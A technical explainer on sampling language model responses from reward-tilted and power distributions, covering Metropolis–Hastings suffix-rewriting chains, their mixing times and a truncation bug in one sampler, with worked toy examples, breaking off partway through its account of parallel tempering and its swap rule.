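# Parallel tempering for reward-tilted language model outputs, and whether its mixing can be verified

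## What is a reward-tilted distribution, and why is it hard to sample from?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Together, these steps define a probability distribution over complete responses. Developers usually want a somewhat different distribution, with more of the answers that people rate highly and fewer harmful ones. The reward-tilted distribution is a standard way to define this goal mathematically. It multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor that grows with the response's score, then rescales the results so that they add to one.

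This distribution is easy to write down but hard to sample from. One method is parallel tempering, which physicists and statisticians devised for other problems long before language models. It runs several random processes side by side at different strengths of tilt and lets them exchange their current responses. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the answers of small open language models. Samples can look good without following the stated distribution, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

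### Tilting a language model

Fix a prompt, and let x stand for a complete response to it. The base model, meaning the language model before any tilting, gives x a probability p(x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. Let r(x) be a reward, a number that scores the whole response. The reward-tilted distribution is

π(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(λ r(y)) over all responses y.

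The tilt strength λ sets how much the reward counts. At λ = 0, the distribution is the same as the base model's. At λ = 2, if one response scores one point higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e², about 7.4. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add to one. It differs from prompt to prompt, and nobody can compute it for a real model because it is a sum over every possible response.

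The reward can be a learned model of human preferences or a safety penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) take r(x) to be the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive. With λ = 1, the tilting factor equals that probability, and Z is the probability that a random response from the base model is inoffensive. This penalty is soft, because it makes a possibly offensive response rarer without ruling it out. A hard ban sets the factor to 1 for permitted responses and 0 for forbidden ones, which is equivalent to an infinite penalty. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word.

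A small example shows how the soft penalty and the hard ban differ. Suppose only three responses exist, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The soft penalty with λ = 1 gives weights 0.06, 0.27 and 0.10, so Z = 0.43 and the tilted probabilities are about 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. A, the worst response, still appears about one time in seven. Raising λ to 4 cuts A's probability to about 0.0002, which is still not zero, and also lowers the ratio of B to C from 2.7 to about 2, although B was nearly harmless. A hard ban on A gives probabilities 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so B and C keep the three-to-one ratio they had in the base model.

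### The same distribution as the solution of a training problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on human ratings, aims at this same distribution. The training objective for a candidate distribution q is the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model:

J(q) = E[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p), with x drawn from q and KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

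The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the second term is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. Set β = 1/λ. Taking logarithms in the definition of π gives r(x) = (1/λ)[log π(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. Put this into J, and the terms in log p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = (1/λ)[log Z − KL(q ‖ π)].

Since log Z does not depend on q, the objective is largest exactly when q = π. Any other q falls short of this maximum by β KL(q ‖ π), as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. The calculation is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. It also notes the proof's connection to variational inference.

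Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, exp(λ r(x)) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior, which is the base model updated on the assumption that its output is good as measured by r. In this interpretation, the KL penalty is useful even if the reward is perfect, because without it the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses. The interpretation also separates choosing a target from approximating it, and either can fail without the other. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so a sampler may reproduce π faithfully and still produce text that nobody would approve.

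*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two identities involving the unknown Z. The divergence of the target from the base model, KL(π ‖ p), equals λ times the mean reward under π, minus log Z. The slope of log Z with respect to λ is that same mean reward. Without Z, we cannot compute the probability of a particular response under the target or how far the target is from the base model.

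### The power distribution

The reward can be the base model's own log-probability, r(x) = log p(x), which requires no human ratings or second model. With λ = α − 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) exp((α − 1) log p(x)) = p(x)^α, and is called the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, derive it as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with this reward. If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is sixteen times as likely at α = 4. As α approaches infinity, all the probability concentrates on the most likely response.

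*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed this target as a way to get better reasoning from a base model without training it, and several later samplers also use it. Its reward measures only likelihood, not safety, so a harmful response that is likely under the base model gains probability along with the good ones. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside the product of two language models, p(x) p′(x), and targets with an external reward. The product is also a tilted distribution, with r = log p′ and λ = 1.

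### Why the target cannot be drawn token by token

Ordinary generation works because the base model supplies each next-token probability directly. To generate from the target in the same way, a program would need the target's next-token probabilities. Let s be the tokens so far, v a candidate for the next token, and w a complete continuation after v. Summing the target over all continuations gives

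π(v | s) ∝ p(v | s) · V(s, v), with V(s, v) = Σ p(w | s, v) exp(λ r(s v w)) over all w.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side still needs rescaling to make the probabilities of all candidates v add to one. The base model already computes the first factor. The second, V, is the expected exponentiated reward over everything the base model might write after v. Rohatgi and colleagues treat it as a value function. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call it a "twist" and describe the target as non-causal, because the right probability for an early token depends on text that has not been written yet. Computing V exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which takes about 10⁴⁷ terms with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only ten tokens left to write. *Multiple Importance Sampling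 for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that no direct way to draw exact samples is available unless the response is a single token.

With a hard ban, V is the probability that the base model will finish the response without breaking the ban. Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy model that writes H letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, under a ban on c. After h permitted letters, V = (2/3)^(H−h). This exact formula is available only because the model is so simple. For a real model, V has to be estimated, and the errors build up. Suppose the estimate in the toy model is 5 per cent too high whenever the newest letter is a. Under the true target, a and b are equally common, but a generator that uses the estimate writes a with probability 1.05/2.05, about 0.512, at every position. The bias would be hard to notice in a short text, but over 6,400 letters the expected count of a's is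 too high by about 78, or roughly two standard deviations.

Rejection sampling does not use V. It draws whole responses from the base model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(λ r(x)). The samples are exact, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that the running time grows with the largest value of π(x)/p(x). This ratio measures coverage, meaning how much probability the base model gives to the responses that the target favours. In the three-letter model the ratio is 3/2 for any single letter, but for 100 letters it is (3/2)¹⁰⁰, so the program must discard about 4 × 10¹⁷ responses for each one it keeps.

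In the worst case, no method can avoid this growth, at least without good information about unfinished responses. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove lower bounds on the work of sampling that grow exponentially with the number T of reasoning steps. One bound covers samplers with no guidance before the end of the response. The other covers samplers guided by an approximate reward model, and it can be avoided only if the model's one-step inconsistency (the gap between its score for a partial response and the average implied by its scores one step later) is small, on the order of 1/T. Sampling may still be easy on some prompts, but these worst-case results rule out a general method that is always fast and needs only the base model and a final score.

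### A lower token temperature gives a different distribution

At temperature 1/α, most language model software raises every next-token probability to the power α and rescales at each step. This does not generally make the whole response follow the power distribution, p(x)^α. Karan and Du call the belief that it does a common misconception, and a model with two tokens is enough to refute it.

The example uses a model from Theodoropoulos and colleagues. Its vocabulary is a and e, where e ends the response. Responses have at most two tokens, and each token has probability 1/2 whenever both are allowed. We set α = 2.

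| Response | Base model | Square each token probability | Square the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| a, then e | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| a, then a | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Two equal token probabilities stay equal after squaring and rescaling, so the temperature setting changes nothing here. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to Z = 3/8, and dividing by Z gives the last column. The results differ because tempering each token ignores what can follow it. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the exact next-token probability of the power distribution is the tempered probability multiplied by a continuation term and then rescaled. The continuation term is the sum of p(w | s, v)^α over all continuations w. The response ends after token e, so its term is 1. The term for token a is (1/2)²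 + (1/2)² = 1/2, so the first token must be e twice as often as a. Tempering and the power distribution give the same probabilities for the last token of a response, because nothing follows it.

The total variation distance between two such distributions, μ and ν, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It also equals half the sum of |μ(x) − ν(x)| over all responses x. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have no responses in common. Between the last two columns of the table it is 1/6, and the event with the largest difference is "the response is e". This distance is well suited to safety questions. If a sampler is within 0.01 of its target, its chance of producing a harmful response is within 0.01 of the target's, whatever one counts as harmful.

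The gap can be much larger. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) constructs two-token models for which the distance is arbitrarily close to 1. The first token is either a, which is always followed by the same completion, or b, which is R times as likely but spreads its probability evenly over N completions. With R = 10, N = 10,000 and α = 2, the temperature setting gives a first token of a about 1 per cent of the time, while the power distribution gives it 99 per cent of the time. The power distribution penalises b because each completion after it is individually rare. The temperature setting favours b because it adjusts the first token's probabilities without accounting for what follows. This difference matters for parallel tempering, where "temperature" refers to the tilt on whole responses and not to the setting in the software.

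### Markov chains and their vocabulary

A program cannot draw from the target directly, but it can compute p(x) and r(x) for any finished response x. The unknown Z cancels in the ratio π(y)/π(x), so the program can also compute this ratio for any two responses x and y, and Markov chain methods need only such ratios.

A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Here a state is a whole response, and a step might discard the second half of the response and write a new one. Let K(x, y) be the probability that one step leads from x to y. The target is the distribution π that the designer wants the chain to produce. Invariance is the property that a chain started from the target stays distributed as the target:

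Σ π(x) K(x, y) = π(y) for every y, with the sum over all x.

The usual way to make the target distribution invariant is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts or rejects each proposed change. Invariance alone doesn't guarantee that a chain converges to the target, because a chain that never moves leaves every distribution invariant. On a finite set of responses, the chain's distribution does converge to the target from every start if the chain can also get from any response to any other and doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Zhou and colleagues restate this result for samplers on text.

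Convergence in the limit does not bound the number of steps a chain needs to get close to its target. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within a stated total variation distance of the target, whatever the starting response. When the mixing time is long, the usual cause is that the target has several modes. A mode is a group of responses that together hold much of the target's probability, separated from other such groups by responses that hold little. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that the modes of a power distribution over reasoning correspond to different lines of argument. For example, a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction may both be likely, while a text that begins as one and ends as the other is unlikely, so small edits seldom turn one proof into the other.

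Suppose a chain's target has two modes with probability 1/2 each. The chain starts in one mode, crosses to the other with probability 1/1,000 at each step, and is perfectly distributed within whichever mode it occupies. After 100 steps, its total variation distance to the target is still 0.41, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 1,950 steps. So even though the chain has the correct target, stopping it after 100 steps gives a sample from the wrong distribution.

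Whether a chain has the right target is therefore a separate question from whether it has run long enough, as the two-token model of Theodoropoulos and colleagues shows. Two samplers start from the response "a, then e" and repeatedly rewrite the end of their current response. The first can always write up to two tokens. Its distance from the power distribution after N ≥ 1 steps is (2/3)(5/8)^N, which is about 0.42 after one step and 0.006 after ten. The second can write only as many tokens as its current response has, so once it accepts a one-token response it can never return to a longer one. Its distance tends to 1/2, so running it longer will not bring it to the power distribution. Early in the run, though, the faulty sampler's error falls faster than the correct one's, so a short test would favour the faulty sampler.

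Both problems occur in practice with Karan and Du's sampler. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found the one-way shortening in its early-stopping implementation. Talwar and colleagues treat the sampler as exact in the limit but criticize its speed. In chains of 400 steps, they observed that it increasingly stagnated around high-probability responses as α increased.

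## How does a single Markov chain move between whole responses?

At each step, most Markov chain samplers for language models keep the beginning of the current response, have the model write a new ending, and then either adopt the new version or stay with the old one. For the reward-tilted distribution, the probability of adopting the new version depends only on the rewards and lengths of the two versions. These chains are slow because they change the end of a response often and the beginning rarely.

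### One step and its acceptance rule

Let len(x) be the number of tokens in x, counting the token that ends it. One step from the current response x goes as follows.

1. Draw a cut position i uniformly from 1 to len(x).
2. Keep the tokens before position i, and let the base model write from there until the response ends. Call the result y.
3. Move to y with probability A(x, y). Otherwise stay at x and count x once more.

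Write q(y | x) for the probability of drawing the cut i and then producing y. The Metropolis–Hastings rule sets

A(x, y) = min(1, [π(y) q(x | y)] / [π(x) q(y | x)]).

With this choice, π(x) q(y | x) A(x, y) equals the smaller of π(x) q(y | x) and π(y) q(x | y), which doesn't change when x and y are swapped. In a chain that already follows the target, as much probability therefore flows from x to y as from y to x, so the target is invariant. The balance holds for each cut position separately, so it still holds when x and y share a long beginning and several different cuts can lead from one to the other.

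Now let s be the part that x and y share before the cut, so that x is s followed by an old ending u, and y is s followed by a new ending w. The target's ratio is

π(y)/π(x) = exp(λ(r(y) − r(x))) · p(w | s)/p(u | s),

since p(s) appears in both p(x) and p(y) and drops out. The proposal's ratio is

q(x | y)/q(y | x) = [p(u | s)/len(y)] / [p(w | s)/len(x)] = [p(u | s)/p(w | s)] · len(x)/len(y).

When we multiply the two, the base probabilities of the endings cancel, which leaves

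A(x, y) = min(1, exp(λ(r(y) − r(x))) · len(x)/len(y)).

The base model's probabilities don't appear in the rule because they already determine how often each ending is proposed. The length factor comes from choosing the cut, since a given position is chosen with probability 1/len(x) when moving from x to y and 1/len(y) when moving back. Moves to longer responses are therefore harder to reverse, and the rule compensates by accepting them less often. With λ = 2, a move from 300 tokens to 200 that loses one point of reward is accepted with probability 1.5 × e⁻², or about 0.20.

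Without the length factor in the acceptance rule, the chain runs normally but samples from the wrong distribution, one proportional to p(x) exp(λ r(x)) len(x). In that distribution, a response of 400 tokens has twice the weight it should have relative to one of 200. Theodoropoulos and colleagues draw the cut from a fixed range 1 to T and leave the response unchanged when the cut falls after its end, so their chain has the right target without the length factor.

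*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) points out that, because of this cancellation, the program needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities. It needs only a reward and a model that can continue a given text, so the method could run on a closed model through an API. If anything other than the unmodified base model writes the endings, the cancellation fails and the program needs token probabilities from both models.

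### From physics to language models

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) identifies this move as transition path sampling, a technique that physicists and chemists had already designed for sampling the trajectories of dynamical systems. The method cuts a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, at some point and simulates a new continuation. A response is also a sequence that a random process generates step by step, so the method applies directly. Dorman and colleagues use it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is hard to read. Tilting the distribution by a readability score let them estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could reach with a similar number of generated tokens.

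*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the move to machine translation. Earlier samplers for text had changed one word at a time. Faria and colleagues argue that such small edits seldom produce plausible sentences and can trap the chain, whereas a model that writes a whole new ending keeps the text fluent. Their main target distribution is proportional to exp(λ r(x)), where r is an automatic score of translation quality. Unlike the tilted distribution, it omits the language model's probability, so two texts with the same score are equally likely even if only one is fluent. They also derive the acceptance rule for the tilted distribution as an alternative.

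QUEST's pseudocode also differs from the three steps above by recording a response only when the chain accepts a move, which drops the repeats that rejections cause. The recorded responses are therefore distributed in proportion to π(x) times the probability of an accepted move out of x. This under-represents high-reward responses, which the chain seldom leaves.

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, makes the tilted distribution the main target. The chain starts from an ordinary response of the base model, and the final answer is the one that agrees best with the other states of the chain, which for a mathematics problem means a majority vote. On grade-school mathematics problems with a reward model trained for the task, QAlign's accuracy kept improving with more computation, while picking the highest-scoring of n responses eventually did worse. This is good evidence that the method is useful,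 but weaker evidence that it samples from the tilted distribution, because a vote can be right even when the individual samples have the wrong distribution.

Karan and Du target the power distribution and build the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072. After adding each block, their sampler takes up to ten Metropolis–Hastings steps, each of which cuts the text at any point so far and proposes a new ending. The endings come from the base model at token temperature 1/α, with α = 4 in most experiments. Let z(s) be the sum of p(v | s)^α over all next tokens v, which is the normalizer for token tempering after the prefix s. Theodoropoulos and colleagues show that the powered probabilities cancel, so the acceptance ratio is the product of z over the prefixes in the new ending, divided by the same product for the old ending. Since z equals 1 when the model gives one token all the probability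 and is smaller otherwise, the chain tends to accept endings in which the model's probability was concentrated on few tokens at each step.

The blocks give the chain a reasonable starting point at each length, but most steps have a different target from the final one. The power distribution over the first 192 tokens differs from their distribution in a complete sample, because that distribution depends on what can follow. For a response of the full length, only the last ten steps use the final target. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates about NT²/(4B) tokens, for N steps per block, a response of T tokens and blocks of B tokens. That is 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary generation at their average length of 679 tokens, and 40 times as many at the maximum length. Accuracy stopped rising at about ten steps per block, but this does not show that the chain had reached its target.

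Zhou and colleagues keep this target and these endings but choose the cut position differently. They compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, which measures uncertainty about the next token, and how much it increases from one position to the next. They then cut at a position with probability proportional to the b-th power of this increase, with b = 4 in the experiments. The idea is that uncertainty jumps at real choices, such as which method of proof to use.

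They tested the idea on 500 competition mathematics problems by rewriting responses from positions with large and small jumps, 16 times each. Rewriting from large-jump positions produced more distinct final answers per rewrite, 0.63 against 0.47 for small-jump positions.

When the choice of cut depends on the text, the acceptance rule includes the factor S(x)/S(y) in place of the length ratio used for uniform cuts. Here S(x) is the sum of the jumps in x, each raised to the power b. The jump at the cut cancels because it depends only on the tokens that the chain keeps, which are the same in x and y.

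| Sampler | Target, up to a constant | Cut | New ending from | Acceptance ratio for a move from x to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST, main version (Faria and colleagues) | exp(λ r(x)) | uniform | base model | exp(λ(r(y) − r(x))) · len(x)/len(y) · p(u after s)/p(w after s) |
| QAlign (Faria and Smith) | p(x) exp(λ r(x)) | uniform | base model | exp(λ(r(y) − r(x))) · len(x)/len(y) |
| Block-by-block power sampler (Karan and Du) | p(x)^α | uniform over the text so far | base model at token temperature 1/α | product of z over w, divided by product of z over u |
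| Decision-point variant (Zhou and colleagues) | p(x)^α | at jumps in entropy | base model at token temperature 1/α | the ratio above, times S(x)/S(y) |

Convergence also requires that every response be reachable. The first three samplers can easily meet this requirement by allowing a cut before the first token. The entropy rule gives probability zero to any position without a jump, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a small uniform probability to every position to make the convergence theorem apply.

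### Why the chains get stuck

A uniform cut seldom falls among the early tokens. If a 1,000-token response sets its method of proof at token 20, only one cut in 50 falls early enough to change it. Faria and Smith acknowledge that the shared beginning limits how fast their chain can explore. Karan and Du's blocks help somewhat, because about 34 of the 160 cuts made while writing 16 blocks fall in the first block on average. Ten of those happen before any later block exists.

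Even when the cut is in the right place, the new ending must score well enough for the chain to accept it. Suppose the current response scores five points more than a new ending usually does, and λ = 2. If the lengths are equal, the chain accepts a typical proposal with probability e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. More generally, if all responses have the same length, the probability that the chain accepts a complete rewrite of x is at most the average of exp(λ(r(y) − r(x))) over base-model responses y. This average equals Z exp(−λ r(x)) = p(x)/π(x), the inverse of the coverage ratio from the discussion of rejection sampling. When the base model gives little probability to the responses that the target favours, the chain therefore has the same difficulty with complete rewrites as rejection sampling has.

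Dorman and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. They capped their readability score at 15 partly because very rare completions that had both extreme scores and high base probability made the acceptance rate very low.

The three-letter model of Rohatgi and colleagues, with strings of 100 letters and c banned, shows how bad the combination can be. A chain that starts from a permitted string accepts a rewrite of the last m letters with probability (2/3)^m. If the cut is chosen uniformly, the chain accepts 2 per cent of its proposals, and an accepted rewrite covers three letters on average. To change the first letter, the chain must cut at position 1 and write 100 permitted letters, starting with the other permitted letter. This happens about once in 8 × 10¹⁹ steps, while rejection sampling needs about 4 × 10¹⁷ responses to produce an entirely new permitted string.

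This target has no separate modes, since every string of a's and b's is equally likely. A chain that redraws one randomly chosen letter at a time comes within total variation distance 1/4 of the target in at most about 900 steps. The difficulty comes from the move, which has to discard everything after the letter it changes. On real text, the analogous fix would be to edit one word at a time, but Faria and colleagues object that such edits seldom leave a plausible sentence.

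### The bottleneck bound

Conductance measures how hard it is for a chain to leave a set of responses. For a set S with target probability at most 1/2, define

Φ(S) = (1/π(S)) Σ π(x) K(x, y), with the sum over x in S and y outside S.

This is the probability of leaving S in one step, for a chain that starts from the target restricted to S. The conductance of the whole chain is the smallest Φ(S) over all such sets. Every set gives a lower bound on the mixing time:

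number of steps to reach distance 1/4 ≥ 1/(4Φ(S)).

To prove this, we start the chain from the target distribution restricted to S. The first step changes this distribution by a total variation distance of Φ(S), and each later step changes it by at most that much, so after t steps it is within tΦ(S) of the starting distribution. The starting distribution is at least 1/2 away from the full target, because it gives no probability to responses outside S, which have at least half of the target's probability. The distance from the target after t steps is therefore at least 1/2 − tΦ(S), which cannot fall to 1/4 before t = 1/(4Φ(S)).

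For two equally likely modes with a crossing probability of 1/1,000 per step, the bound is 250 steps, and the chain needs 347. For the three-letter model, if S is the set of strings that begin with a, Φ(S) is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. A single set with a small Φ(S) proves that a chain is slow, but a large Φ(S) for one set does not rule out a bottleneck at another.

Zhou and colleagues use conductance to analyze where to cut. They model the possible responses as a tree in which most tokens have only one possible successor and a few positions are decisions among several tokens. If the first decision comes at position d of T, a cut at a uniformly random position changes it with probability at most d/T per step. The conductance bound then gives a mixing time of at least T/(4d) steps, or 75 steps for a decision at token 10 of 3,000, even if the chain accepts every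 proposal. Cutting only at the k decisions reduces the mixing time to order k in this model.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: all complete paths have nearly equal target probability, the proposals cover them almost evenly, and entropy jumps occur only at the decisions. Under these conditions the chain rarely rejects a good restart, so the theorem covers rare early cuts but not the loss of reward that follows them.

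The experiments fit this limited reading. Zhou and colleagues compared their cuts with uniform ones on two models and three benchmarks. Their cuts gave higher accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, using paired tests. The largest gain, from 72.1 to 78.3 per cent, was on the competition mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Better accuracy is also only indirect evidence of faster mixing.

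### An error that no run length removes

All of these chains eventually approach their targets if the program implements the rule correctly. The early-stopping implementation of Karan and Du's sampler breaks the rule. The published algorithm always regenerates text up to the end of the current block, but this implementation stops at the length of the current response, so a response that shrinks can never grow back. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found this one-way shortening.

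The exact Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject the first shortening, because the reverse move has probability zero and so A(x, y) = 0. The implementation can accept it because it compares token scores only up to the end of the shorter response, and those scores don't reveal the zero. The chain can therefore move from long responses to short ones but not back.

The earlier two-token model, again with α = 2, is small enough that we can derive the error exactly. Its target distribution gives probability 2/3 to "e" and 1/6 each to "a, then e" and "a, then a". Each proposed token is a or e with probability 1/2 each.

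Take the correct sampler first. It draws the cut from positions 1 and 2 and can always write up to two tokens. From a two-token response, it moves to "e" with probability 1/4: it cuts at position 1 half the time, writes e half the time, and always accepts. From "e", it returns to a two-token response with probability 1/8, because the acceptance probability in that direction is 1/2. If u is the probability of being at "e", one step changes it to

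(7/8)u + (1/4)(1 − u) = 1/4 + (5/8)u.

The fixed point is u = 2/3, as it should be, and each step multiplies the deviation from it by 5/8. The chain starts from "a, then e", where the deviation is 2/3. After the first step the two longer responses are equally likely, so the distance after N ≥ 1 steps is (2/3)(5/8)^N, as stated earlier.

The truncating sampler leaves the two-token responses in the same way, with probability 1/4 per step, so the chance that it still has two tokens after N steps is (3/4)^N. Once it holds a single token, it can only write another single token, "e" or an unfinished "a", each with probability 1/2, so in the long run it spends half its time at each. The target gives the unfinished "a" probability zero, so the distance tends to 1/2.

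| Steps | Distance with a fixed horizon | Distance with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.462 |

The two samplers have equal error after one step, and the correct sampler has lower error at every later step. The truncating sampler's error falls until step 4 and then rises. If the initial response follows the target distribution exactly, a single truncating step moves the distribution a distance of 1/3 away from the target, while a correct step leaves it unchanged.

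For longer responses, Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove a general lower bound. Let m be the target probability of responses longer than a chosen length h. If no step can lengthen a response, and every response longer than h has at least probability δ of shrinking to h tokens or fewer in one step, then the distance after N steps is at least m − (1 − δ)^N. The long-run error is therefore at least m. In the two-token model, h = 1 gives m = 1/3, which is less than the true limit of 1/2 because the bound does not count the probability wasted on the unfinished "a". Swaps between parallel chains cannot remove the bias, since they only move existing responses between chains and never lengthen them.

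Giving every response the same horizon T solves this problem. The program fills the positions after the end of a response with a dummy symbol and lets each rewrite run up to T, however short the current response is. A response that ended early can then grow again, and every move can be reversed. The horizon becomes part of the target distribution, so text that reaches T without ending counts as a complete response.

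With this correction, Theodoropoulos and colleagues prove that each round of updates multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 − ε. For a single chain with one update per round, ε is the product of two numbers. The first is the probability of a cut at position 1. The second is the probability that a complete rewrite produces a given response, divided by that response's target probability, for the response where this ratio is smallest. In the two-token model, ε is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which gives exactly the factor 5/8. For a horizon of 3,072 tokens with uniform cuts, ε is at most 1/3,072 and can be far smaller. Theodoropoulos and colleagues state that the theorem does not certify a small error for runs of practical length.

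## How does parallel tempering work on language model responses?

Parallel tempering runs several copies of the previous section's chain at once, each with a different tilt strength, and regularly proposes swapping the current responses of two chains. A chain with a weak tilt often accepts moves to lower-reward responses, so it can leave one group of good responses and find another. Swaps can then move the responses it finds to the chain with the full tilt, and an acceptance rule for the swaps keeps each chain's target distribution unchanged.

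### Where the method comes from

Parallel tempering began with spin glasses, which are models of magnets with random couplings that push some neighbouring atoms to align and others to point in opposite directions. These models have many low-energy arrangements separated by energy barriers, and a simulation at low temperature tends to stay in the first arrangement it reaches. In 1986 Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang simulated copies of a spin glass at a series of temperatures and let copies at neighbouring temperatures exchange part of their configurations.

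In their review *Parallel Tempering*, Earl and Deem credit the form now in use, in which two copies exchange their complete configurations, to the statistician Charles Geyer, whose 1991 paper *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Maximum Likelihood* was about fitting statistical models. Hukushima and Nemoto independently introduced the same exchange in physics in their 1996 paper *Exchange Monte Carlo Method and Application to Spin Glass Simulations*.

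Hukushima and Nemoto tested parallel tempering on a three-dimensional spin glass with 32 temperatures. Reversing every spin leaves this model's energy unchanged, so the distribution of a certain similarity measure between two copies must be symmetric about zero. In a system of 4,096 spins at low temperature, parallel tempering produced a symmetric distribution after 300,000 steps. An ordinary simulation of the same length produced a far from symmetric one, which showed that it had not converged. Target distributions over text seldom have a known symmetry that could be used to detect such a failure.

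Chemists later combined the exchanges with transition path sampling, the technique behind the text method's other step, rewriting the end of a response. Earl and Deem describe how Vlugt and Smit exchanged whole trajectories between temperatures, well before large language models existed.

### The algorithm

The ladder has K rungs with tilt strengths λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ_K. The cold rung has λ₁ = λ, the full tilt. The hottest rung has the weakest tilt, which may be zero. Rung k has its own target,

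π_k(x) = p(x) exp(λ_k r(x)) / Z_k,

and the state of the algorithm is a list of K complete responses, one per rung. The joint target is the product

Π(x₁, …, x_K) = π₁(x₁) π₂(x₂) ⋯ π_K(x_K).

Under this joint target, the responses are independent, and the response at the cold rung follows the reward-tilted distribution exactly. The program can start with K draws from the base model. It then repeats the following round.

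1. At each rung k, take one or more local steps, such as rewriting the end of the response, with λ_k in the acceptance rule. If λ_k = 0, simply draw a fresh response from the base model.
2. For some or all pairs of neighbouring rungs, propose to exchange the two responses, and accept or reject each exchange by the swap rule derived below.
3. Record the response at the cold rung, whether or not it has changed.

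The local steps at rung k leave π_k invariant and don't change the responses at other rungs, so they leave the product of the rungs' distributions invariant. The swap rule also leaves this product invariant, and so does any sequence of local steps and swaps. Therefore, if the choice of which pairs to try swapping doesn't depend on the responses, the swap schedule can affect how fast responses move along the ladder but not the target distribution.

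Published versions schedule the swaps differently. In *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering*, Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2019) alternate between rounds that pair rungs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, and rounds that pair rungs 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. No rung belongs to two pairs in the same round, so all the swaps can run at once. Theodoropoulos and colleagues go through the neighbouring pairs in order and carry out each accepted swap before trying the next, so a response can move several rungs in one round.

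The program can carry out a swap by moving the responses between rungs or, equivalently, by leaving each response on its machine and exchanging the tilt strengths, which changes each replica's rung. Syed and colleagues prefer exchanging tilt strengths when the replicas run on separate machines, because a tilt strength is one number and a state can be large. Either way, the output must come from a rung chosen in advance, because picking whichever rung holds the best-looking response at the end would change the distribution of the output.

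Theodoropoulos and colleagues combine this algorithm with Karan and Du's block-by-block construction. Every replica extends its unfinished response by a block of tokens, takes local steps, and then attempts swaps. This cycle repeats until the responses reach their maximum length, which is the same at every rung to avoid the truncation fault. As with a single chain, each new block supplies only a starting point, and only the moves made at maximum length have the final target.

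### The swap rule

Suppose rungs i and j hold the responses x_i and x_j. The proposal to exchange them is its own reverse, so the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is just the joint target after the exchange divided by the joint target before it. The other rungs drop out, which leaves

[π_i(x_j) π_j(x_i)] / [π_i(x_i) π_j(x_j)].

The numerator contains p(x_j) p(x_i) / (Z_i Z_j), and so does the denominator. After these cancel, only the exponentials remain:

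exp(λ_i r(x_j) + λ_j r(x_i) − λ_i r(x_i) − λ_j r(x_j)).

Collecting terms gives the probability of accepting the swap,

min(1, exp((λ_i − λ_j)(r(x_j) − r(x_i)))).

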